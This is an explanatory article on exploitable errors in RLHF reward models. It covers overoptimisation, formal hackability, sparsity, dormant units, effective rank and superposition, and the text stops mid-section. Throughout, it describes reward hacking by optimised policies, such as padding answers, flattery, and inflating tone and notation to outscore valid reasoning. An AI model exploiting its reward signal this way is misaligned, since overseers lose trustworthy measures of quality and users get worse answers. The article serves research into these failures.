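# How reward model capacity and unused units affect exploitable errors

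## What is an exploitable error in a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to another AI model's output, usually text. Developers fit the network to people's choices between pairs of outputs so that its score can stand in for human judgement. They then train the other model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn language models that just continue a text into assistants such as ChatGPT. But the reward model only approximates human judgement. Where it scores a bad output too highly, training the policy to raise the score can make that output common.

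The number of such errors in a reward model may depend on its capacity, meaning roughly how large the network is and how much of it is used. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, split the task of making an AI system follow its user's intentions into two steps: learn a reward function from the user's feedback, then optimise a policy for that reward. They assumed that developers could extract those intentions from data "with enough model capacity and the right training algorithms".

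### How a reward model is built

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The network's last layer, the unembedding layer, converts its internal state into one number for every token in the vocabulary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, describes replacing that layer with a projection to a single number. The other layers stay, so a reward model is nearly as large as the language model it came from, unless that model is small, because the unembedding layer makes up much of a small network. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues removed the unembedding layers from open language models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion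 parameters, and the resulting reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion.

The training data are comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. The most common kind of reward model, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), turns scores into predicted choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise preference:

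$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the output the person chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all the pairs. If the chosen output scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model predicts the person's choice with probability 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

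Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model can therefore be wrong by the same amount on every output without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this point to show that inaccuracy by itself is not the problem. The loss also covers only the outputs in the training pairs. It does not directly determine the scores of other kinds of output, which depend on how the network generalises.

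The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy is rarely close to 100%, partly because people disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on a subset of the roughly 65,000 comparisons they collected between summaries of Reddit posts. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in many runs to imitate such disagreement, and their reward models reached 60 to 75% accuracy on validation data. An ordinary reward model therefore misranks many pairs, but most of those mistakes never cause trouble.

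### How a policy raises the score

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

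$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the policy it started from and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It keeps the policy exploring, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training.

The average of that logarithm over the new policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the new policy produces only outputs from the old policy's rarest 1%, in their old proportions, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

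For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At n = 1,000 the formula gives about 5.9 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to n = 60,000, where it gives only about 10. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, not an equality as earlier work had taken it to be. If a policy has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is usually the case with long texts.

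Reinforcement learning reaches much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling. Most of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues stayed below 150 nats, while their largest best-of-n experiment, with 12,500 draws, reached 8.4. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same gain, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. Within one method, KL is a good measure of how hard someone has optimised.

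### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that the policy optimises. To see whether optimisation has helped, experimenters need a second score that represents true quality, but asking people to judge every output at every stage is too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. Its score is called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels instead of human ones. This let them track both scores as they optimised a policy against a proxy. However, because the gold model is itself a reward model, this design can't detect errors that it shares with the proxy.

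Overoptimisation occurs when the policy keeps raising the proxy reward after the gold reward has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in gold reward for reward models of different sizes. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen overoptimisation with human judges. Light optimisation gave summaries that people liked better, but more optimisation gave worse ones, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues attributed this to the reward model's "limited capacity" and to the small, narrow set of comparisons it had learned from.

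Errors in a reward model do not always make the gold reward fall when a policy is optimised against the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both the gold reward and the noise follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for the proxy then still raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises the proxy. If the noise and the gold reward vary equally, each point gained on the proxy adds half a point of gold reward. Such errors slow the policy's improvement but never make it worse, however long optimisation continues. For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to be concentrated among the outputs with the highest scores.

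### When an error becomes exploitable

An error is exploitable if the reward model overrates an output, the policy can reach that output through optimisation, and the overrating is large enough for the output to be selected over others.

Overrating matters because optimisation pushes the policy towards answers with high scores. If a reward model underrates an excellent answer, the policy misses a chance to improve, but optimisation doesn't push it towards the underrated answer.

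Whether the policy can reach an output is a matter of degree. Wahi notes that a language model gives some positive probability to practically every text, so what matters is whether a given amount of search will find it. If the initial policy produces some overrated text once in a billion draws, best-of-1,000 will find it about once in a million attempts. Reinforcement learning can reach outputs that sampling cannot, since each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Some errors need no search, such as a bias towards long summaries, because any policy can write a longer summary. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues had this bias. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the model ranked the better version higher 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

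A numerical example illustrates the third condition. Suppose a policy's outputs are bad 1% of the time, and a reward model scores those bad outputs far above everything else but ranks all the others correctly. Best-of-n returns a bad output whenever at least one is among the n draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. If the reward model instead places the same bad outputs in the middle of the ranking, it still overestimates them, since they belong at the bottom. The last column below shows this case, using the selection probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derive.

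| Outputs drawn | KL bound (nats) | Bad output returned if scored above all others | Bad output returned if scored at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 9.6% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | practically never |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | over 99.99% | practically never |

Selection cleans up the median error by itself and turns the top-scoring one into the policy's normal behaviour.

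Held-out accuracy barely differs between the two flaws. If the test pairs come from the same policy, about 2% of them set a bad output against a good one. The reward model gets all of those pairs wrong in the top-scoring case, which lowers accuracy by two points, and half of them wrong in the median case, which lowers it by one. Even the worse flaw would go unnoticed in practice. A reward model that is right on 70% of the other pairs would have an accuracy of about 68.6% with the flaw, which is within sampling error of 70% on a test set of 1,000 pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise finds in experiments that accuracy alone can fail to capture potential overoptimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the pairs in public benchmarks often differ from what the policy writes during training, so the measured accuracy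 may not apply to the policy's outputs.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Best-of-n does too, because it uses only their order, but in reinforcement learning the margin matters. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. If all the good outputs in the example share one score and the bad 1% score $4.6\beta$ higher, which is a small margin when the penalty is weak, the bad ones make up half of what that policy produces.

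A slightly richer example from Wahi reproduces the whole curve of overoptimisation. It has five possible outputs with known true values. The proxy ranks them correctly except for two mediocre ones, which get the two highest scores but which the policy produces only 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Without selection, the average true value is 0.31. Selection first removes the common worthless outputs, raising the average to 0.68 at best-of-8. With more samples, it increasingly picks the two overrated outputs, and the average falls to 0.29 by best-of-100, lower than with no selection, and eventually to about 0.10. Wahi also tries a second proxy, which overrates the worthless output that the policy produces half the time. With that proxy, best-of-n lowers the true value from the start. Staying close to the initial policy therefore protects against rare errors far better than against common ones.

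### Why nearly every reward model is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks the first above the second while the true reward ranks the second above the first. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any plan it ranks higher is at least as good for the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter.

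Skalse and colleagues then prove that unhackable proxies almost never exist. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. They also show that other unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the finite-set theorem needs one more condition to exclude a degenerate case, but its conclusion still holds.

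The result implies that practically every learned reward model, large or small, is hackable in this sense. But the definition is broader than the three conditions above. It requires only one misranked pair of policies, and it includes cases where the proxy underrates good behaviour, which Skalse and colleagues consider much less worrying. They also stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Two hackable reward models can still differ in how many outputs they overrate, how easily a policy finds those outputs, and how far those outputs outscore good ones.

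It is not obvious whether a reward model that uses less of its capacity should have more of these exploitable errors or fewer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it takes "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". This might suggest that a network using fewer dimensions has fewer places where abnormally high scores can occur. By contrast, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists limited model capacity among the causes of reward hacking, since a model with too little capacity may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

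## How are capacity, sparsity and unused units measured?

A reward model can have less capacity than another in several ways. It may have fewer parameters, many of its weights may be zero, most of its units may be inactive, or its activations may vary in only a few directions. Each has its own measure, and a network can score low on one and high on the rest. So experiments with smaller reward models may not predict what happens when a large one is pruned or when many of its units become inactive.

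### Parameters and units

Nominal capacity is the number of parameters in a network. Coste and colleagues varied this number in their reward models. Counting parameters requires no data, but for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, researchers must choose whether to count all parameters or only those used for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the language models that Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) examined in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token.

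Effective capacity is the part of a network's capacity that it uses on given inputs. Most estimates of it start from the activations of the network's units. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, the majority of parameters sit in feed-forward layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, give the formula for the most common design, SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use:

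$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}}$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers that describes one token, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is an activation function applied to each number. The list inside the large brackets contains the activation of each unit in the layer. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ has one row per unit, and the layer's output is the sum of these rows, each multiplied by its unit's activation. A unit with an activation of zero therefore adds nothing to the output for that token.

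### Three kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that equal zero. Engineers usually produce it by pruning, that is, by setting weights to zero or removing whole units, during training or afterwards. A common rule is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values. Once pruning ends, weight sparsity is the same for every input. It is also a poor measure of how many dimensions a layer can pass on. A 512-by-512 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.8% sparse, yet it passes on all 512 dimensions unchanged. A matrix filled with ones has no sparsity, and it reduces every input to a single number, the sum of the input's entries.

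Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's activations that are zero for a given input. It varies from one text to the next because different texts activate different units. A network with no zero weights can have high activation sparsity.

The third kind, sparsity of latent factors, is the share of latent factors with a weight of zero for a given input. Latent factors are learned patterns whose weighted sum describes a layer's activations. An additional component, such as a sparse autoencoder, produces this description and is trained to avoid using many factors at once. If four units all have an activation of 3, activation sparsity is zero, but a single factor can describe the layer if one of the learned patterns is equal activation across all four units. There can be more factors than units because a layer may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

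### Dormant units

A dormant unit stays at or near zero on average over many inputs. The usual score for dormancy comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who saw such units accumulate in reinforcement learning agents. They divide a unit's mean absolute activation by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

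where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, $H$ is the number of units in the layer and $D$ is the set of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose a layer has four units with mean absolute activations of 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02. Their average is 1, so their scores are the same four numbers. The last unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.025 but not at 0.01. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1 in different experiments and describe the threshold as a setting that needs tuning. They also write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under their formula the scores average 1. Anyone who reuses the thresholds should follow the formula, because if the scores of 512 units summed to 1, the average unit would score 0.002 and count as dormant at 0.025.

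The score compares a unit only with others in its layer, so a few very strong units can make all the others count as dormant. If 99 units have a mean activation of 1 and one unit has 10,000, the layer's average is about 101, and each of the 99 ordinary units scores just under 0.01. A similar effect may explain a result in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), where more than 95% of the units in one layer of a 53-million-parameter language model were dormant at a threshold of 0.01. The formula implies that the remaining units, less than 5% of the layer, carried at least 99% of its total activation. A high percentage of dormant units can therefore mean either that most units are idle or that a few are extremely active.

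Other researchers draw the line elsewhere, sometimes under the same name:

- *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) uses the strictest definition: a unit is inactive if it outputs exactly zero on the entire training set, and dead if it then stays that way.
- *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues for its count of dormant neurons but uses an absolute cut-off, for example 0.00001. If every activation in a layer were a millionth, this rule would classify all the units as dormant, and the relative score would classify none.
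- *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) argues for a separate criterion for each activation function, since their outputs differ so much in scale.

A unit with a low average activation can still be important. A unit with a mean activation of 0.02 and an outgoing weight of 100 affects the next layer as much as a unit with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 1. Sokar and colleagues acknowledge that weakly active units could in theory matter, though removing the dormant ones did not change their agents' performance.

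### Effective rank and representation collapse

Units can all be active and still carry the same information. Effective rank is meant to catch this. Researchers run many inputs through a network and collect the activations of one layer, usually the last before the output, in a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per input and one column per unit. The singular values of that matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, measure how large the activations are along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the smallest number of directions that accounts for 99% of the total:

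$$\mathrm{srank}_{\delta}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, they sum to 16.1, and 99% of that is 15.94. The two largest sum to 15 and the three largest sum to 16, so the effective rank is 3.

Kumar and colleagues applied the formula to critics, which are networks that learn to predict reward during reinforcement learning. In critics for Atari games, the last hidden layer had 512 units, but its effective rank often ended up between 20 and 100. The researchers describe such a critic as a high-capacity network that behaves like a low-capacity one.

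The measure is easy to apply to reward models, because a reward model's score is also a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer. With an effective rank of 3, three numbers capture nearly everything this layer represents about an output. But the formula leaves out the weights in that sum. In the example above, activations along the fourth direction are a hundredth the size of those along the first, but they affect the score equally if the reward model weights the fourth direction a hundred times more heavily.

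Representation collapse is a fall in effective rank, so that a network represents different inputs in nearly the same way. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, observed an extreme case in game-playing policies trained with PPO. Nearly every unit in the last hidden layer went dead, so the policy's output depended only on a constant and it chose actions with the same probabilities in every situation. A reward model in this condition would give every output the same score. Milder declines can be useful. Kumar and colleagues note that rank also falls in supervised learning, where this usually helps a network generalise. Reward models are also trained by supervised learning, so a low effective rank does not by itself indicate damage.

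Published ranks are hard to compare, because Moalla and colleagues list five formulas in use. For the singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, the formula of Kumar and colleagues gives 3. Principal component analysis squares the singular values first, which gives 2. A formula based on entropy gives 2.4:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The standard rank function in PyTorch, a neural network library, counts every direction that can be distinguished from rounding error and normally gives 4. The remaining formula counts the singular values above a fixed cut-off, after adjusting for the number of inputs. When Moalla and colleagues tracked all five during training, the trends mostly agreed, with average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99, but the absolute values differed. Comparing one network's rank over time is therefore safer than comparing ranks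 from two papers.

### How the measures come apart

If four units always fire identically, none of them is dormant, but their effective rank is 1 because one number describes all four. A layer can also have a high rank even when half its units are dead. The table shows these measures for four hypothetical layers of 512 units each, measured on many inputs. In these examples, units that vary independently do so around zero and by equal amounts.

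| Behaviour of the 512 units | Zero activations on each input | Dormant units | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fire identically | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Half are dead and half vary independently | 50% | 50% | 254 |
| One fires on each input, all equally often and equally strongly | 99.8% | 0% | 507 |
| All vary independently | 0% | 0% | 507 |

All four layers have the same nominal capacity. The layer with the most dormant units has 254 times the effective rank of the one where all units fire together. The layer with the highest activation sparsity has no dormant units, because every unit fires on some inputs.

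The link between dormancy and rank can be weak in real networks too. When Sokar and colleagues reset dormant units throughout an agent's training on one Atari game, the effective rank of its last hidden layer rose only from 449 to 471, out of 512.

### The threshold problem in transformers

Sokar and colleagues counted dormant units mostly in networks that use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A ReLU unit can therefore switch off completely. SiLU, another activation function, multiplies a number $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns −3 into −0.14 and −10 into −0.0005. Its output is exactly 0 only when $z$ is 0. At a threshold of 0, practically no unit in a transformer with SiLU is dormant, and at any other threshold the count depends on the value the experimenter chose.

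Szatkowski and colleagues get around this by measuring how many activations a model can do without. They keep the largest activations in a layer until these make up a chosen share of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02, a share of 99% removes only the smallest, while a share of 70% removes the two smallest. They then lower the share until the model's accuracy on a set of tests falls to 99% of its original level. The sparsity at that point is the model's critical sparsity.

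Critical sparsity is far higher than any plausible share of dormant units. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could skip 70% of their feed-forward units on each token with less than a 3% rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, if the right units were known in advance. They also found that activations roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, here at zero. If the fit were exact, a cut-off of 0.025 times the layer's average magnitude would remove only 2.5% of the activations on a given input, and removing 70% would take a cut-off of 1.2 times the average. So most of the units a model can skip on one token are not dormant, and many of them matter on another token.

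Larger models can do without a larger share of their units. Szatkowski and colleagues measured a critical sparsity of 50% in the feed-forward units of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 74% in the 27-billion-parameter version. Effective rank relative to layer width also fell with model size. But the larger model still needed nearly four times as many active units per token, about 345,000 compared with 89,000, based on the published layer sizes. A large reward model can therefore have both more unused units and more used ones than a small reward model. The trend in critical sparsity has exceptions, such as Qwen2.5, which reached 71% with 3 billion parameters and 66% with 32 billion.

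These figures come from language models, and further training can change them. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the figure for the largest Gemma model from 74% to 84%. Training on human comparisons might also change it.

Unused units can also be identified by their gradients, which show how much a small change in a unit's activation would change the training loss. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that low activation is a poor sign of inactivity in networks that have activation functions other than ReLU, parallel branches, or normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Modern transformers have all three. Liu and colleagues' score is the dormancy score with the average size of a unit's gradient in place of its average activation. The two scores agree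 on completely dead units in simple ReLU networks. In more complex agents for simulated walking tasks, resetting units worked better when they were chosen by the gradient score. Liu and colleagues leave large transformers to future work.

The gradient score relates to a network's ability to learn rather than the capacity it uses now. Moalla and colleagues tested that ability directly. They took copies of a network from different points in its training, trained each copy on the same new task for the same number of steps, and measured the remaining error.

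### Every measure of use depends on the inputs

Parameter counts and weight sparsity depend only on the network, while activation sparsity, dormancy and effective rank also depend on the inputs the experimenter runs through it. For example, critical sparsity in the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B ranged from 51% on one test to 83% on another.

These measurements also depend on the number of inputs. Effective rank can't exceed the number of inputs, so a batch of 64 texts can reveal at most 64 directions. In the third layer of the table, where one unit fires on each input, a batch of 64 would leave at least 448 of the 512 units silent, and they would seem dormant. Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant units with batches of 32 and 1,024, but a network with sparser activations may need many more inputs.

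The most serious difficulty for reward models is that their inputs change during optimisation. Suppose a unit responds only to outputs that repeat one sentence many times, with an activation of 5, in a large layer whose average is 1. Human comparisons contain no such outputs, so the unit's score on them is 0. The initial policy produces them 1% of the time, which gives a score of 0.05, still dormant at a threshold of 0.1. If optimisation makes half of the outputs repetitive, the score rises to 2.5, and the unit is among the more active in its layer. Pruning the unit as dormant would not change accuracy on held-out comparisons, but it would change the rewards given to the optimised policy's outputs. Whether pruning helped would depend on whether the unit raised or lowered those rewards.

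Effective rank can also understate how well a reward model separates outputs. As a policy settles on one style of answer, its outputs become more alike, and so do the reward model's activations. If the policy wrote the same answer to the same prompt every time, the measured rank would be 1, even for a reward model that separates other outputs well. Developers usually keep the reward model's weights fixed while they optimise the policy, in which case any change in its dormancy or rank comes from the policy's outputs, not the network.

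A critic keeps learning during the same phase, so its dormant units can reflect changes in its weights as well as in its inputs. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects dormant units with overoptimisation in image generators, but it counted those units in a critic and not in the reward model itself. The critic was a small five-layer network that took its input from the reward model's encoder.

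## Why could less capacity make errors easier or harder to exploit?

A reward model with less capacity may lose features that it needs to tell good outputs from bad ones, which should make it easier to exploit. (A feature is any property of an input that a network represents, such as a polite tone.) The model may also be unable to learn the mistakes in its training data, which should make it harder to exploit. These two mechanisms should produce different patterns in experiments, so the evidence can help to tell them apart.

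### Features that a small model leaves out

Suppose people choose answers only for their accuracy, and length has a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy. A reward model too small to check accuracy can still learn to measure length. If length and accuracy both follow bell curves, this model ranks 63% of pairs correctly, about as well as some of the reward models that Coste and colleagues trained. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers, and once it does, length no longer indicates accuracy. A larger model that checks accuracy directly would not reward padding.

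The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* bases a general account, the proxy compression hypothesis, on this kind of loss. Human judgement depends on many features of an output, but a reward model computes its score from a compressed version of them. The features that survive compression tend to be easy to measure, such as length or deferential formatting. A policy can increase these "survivor features" more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so optimisation favours them.

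Only part of this compression depends on the reward model's size. According to the survey, it also comes from limited context windows and from checking only whether the final answer is right, and adding parameters fixes neither. The harm comes from features that the network discards before it computes the score. Outputting a single number is not a problem in itself, because the gold reward is also a single number.

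An omitted feature can do a lot of damage even when the proxy measures everything else correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100.

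Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Optimising the proxy shifts resources towards revenue and engagement. The total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If optimisation continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start. True value rises and then falls, as in overoptimisation, although the proxy contains no noise and doesn't reward anything bad.

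Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. True utility can fall below any given level if an omitted attribute can drop far enough and extreme gains in other attributes cannot make up for it. The proof assumes that the attributes compete for a shared resource. This is sometimes true of text, since more praise in an answer of fixed length leaves less room for caveats. But a padded answer can be just as accurate as a short one, in which case the padding only wastes the reader's time.

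If omitted features are the main problem, optimising against a smaller reward model should produce a lower peak in gold reward. The exploits should also be familiar ones, such as length and flattery, because a small network keeps the cues that are common in its training data.

### Features that share too few dimensions

A small network can also keep a feature but confuse it with others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five in directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Storing features in overlapping directions like this, called superposition, works because rare features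 seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere.

To read the strength of feature 1 from such a layer, a network measures how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. Each other feature contributes in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 at 72 degrees and −0.81 at 144 degrees:

$$\text{readout}_1 = f_1 + 0.31\,(f_2 + f_5) - 0.81\,(f_3 + f_4)$$

Suppose a reward model uses this readout as its score. Feature 1 stands for a valid argument, and its two neighbours, features 2 and 5, stand for a confident tone and formal notation. In the training data, no feature has a strength above 1. An output with a valid argument and no other features scores 1.0. An output with an invalid argument but full-strength tone and notation scores 0.62, so the reward model still ranks the two correctly. But if a policy raises both tone and notation to a strength of 2, the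 output scores 1.24 without a valid argument. Adding a valid argument would raise the score to 2.24, but tone and notation may be much easier to produce.

The damage from interference depends on how many features share each dimension. If there is no superposition, changing the five features by a total distance of 0.1 moves the readout by at most 0.1. In the pentagon, the most effective change of the same size moves it by

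$$0.1 \times \sqrt{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} \approx 0.158$$

This is 1.58 times as far, and 1.58 is the square root of 2.5, the number of features per dimension. The same relation holds for any set of features spread evenly over its dimensions.

A wider network is not automatically safer, because it may also store more features. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the typical overlap between two features is inversely proportional to the square root of the layer's width, so a layer four times as wide has half the overlap. But if the wider layer also stores four times as many features, the number of features per dimension stays the same, and so does the effect of a change that exploits all the overlaps at once.

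Experiments support the link between superposition and vulnerability, but they used toy models and image classifiers. They measured vulnerability with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. When Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10% of the average input's size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations.

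Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. They varied how often features occurred in the training data of 30 networks, which changes how many features a network stores. Networks that stored more features were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues used. The pattern also held under a more standard attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. In the reverse experiment, networks trained to resist attacks stored fewer features, with about half the average overlap found in ordinary networks.

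Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they compared versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active latent factors in the classifier's final stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features.

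Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, directly controlled the number of dimensions in a toy network's middle layer. The network adds up the evidence for each of several classes and picks the class with the most. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. This second test separates the effect of crowding more classes into the layer from the effect of the layer's size.

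Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into image classifiers for ten kinds of object and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This correlation doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The two-dimensional classifier was also much worse at its ordinary task, with 59% accuracy compared with 89%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

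Compression can also concentrate a network's sensitivity. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, 2025) shows that networks whose units or directions are easy to compress can have a few highly sensitive directions, which attackers can exploit.

How far these results apply to reward models is uncertain. The attackers in these experiments could adjust each input number slightly, and they usually knew how the output would respond. A policy has to write text and learns only from scores, so it may be unable to produce the combination of features that an attack requires. But a policy can make large changes to the input. If crowding matters in reward models, narrowing a layer without changing the training data should produce odd exploits that combine unrelated features, not just more padding.

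### Mistakes that a small model cannot learn

One argument for small reward models is that they may fit fewer of the errors in their training labels. If an experimenter flips a quarter of the labels at random, as Coste and colleagues did, a reward model that agrees with clearly more than 75% of its training labels must have fitted some of the flips. A network with enough capacity can fit all of them, while a smaller one may only be able to learn the patterns that most of the labels share.

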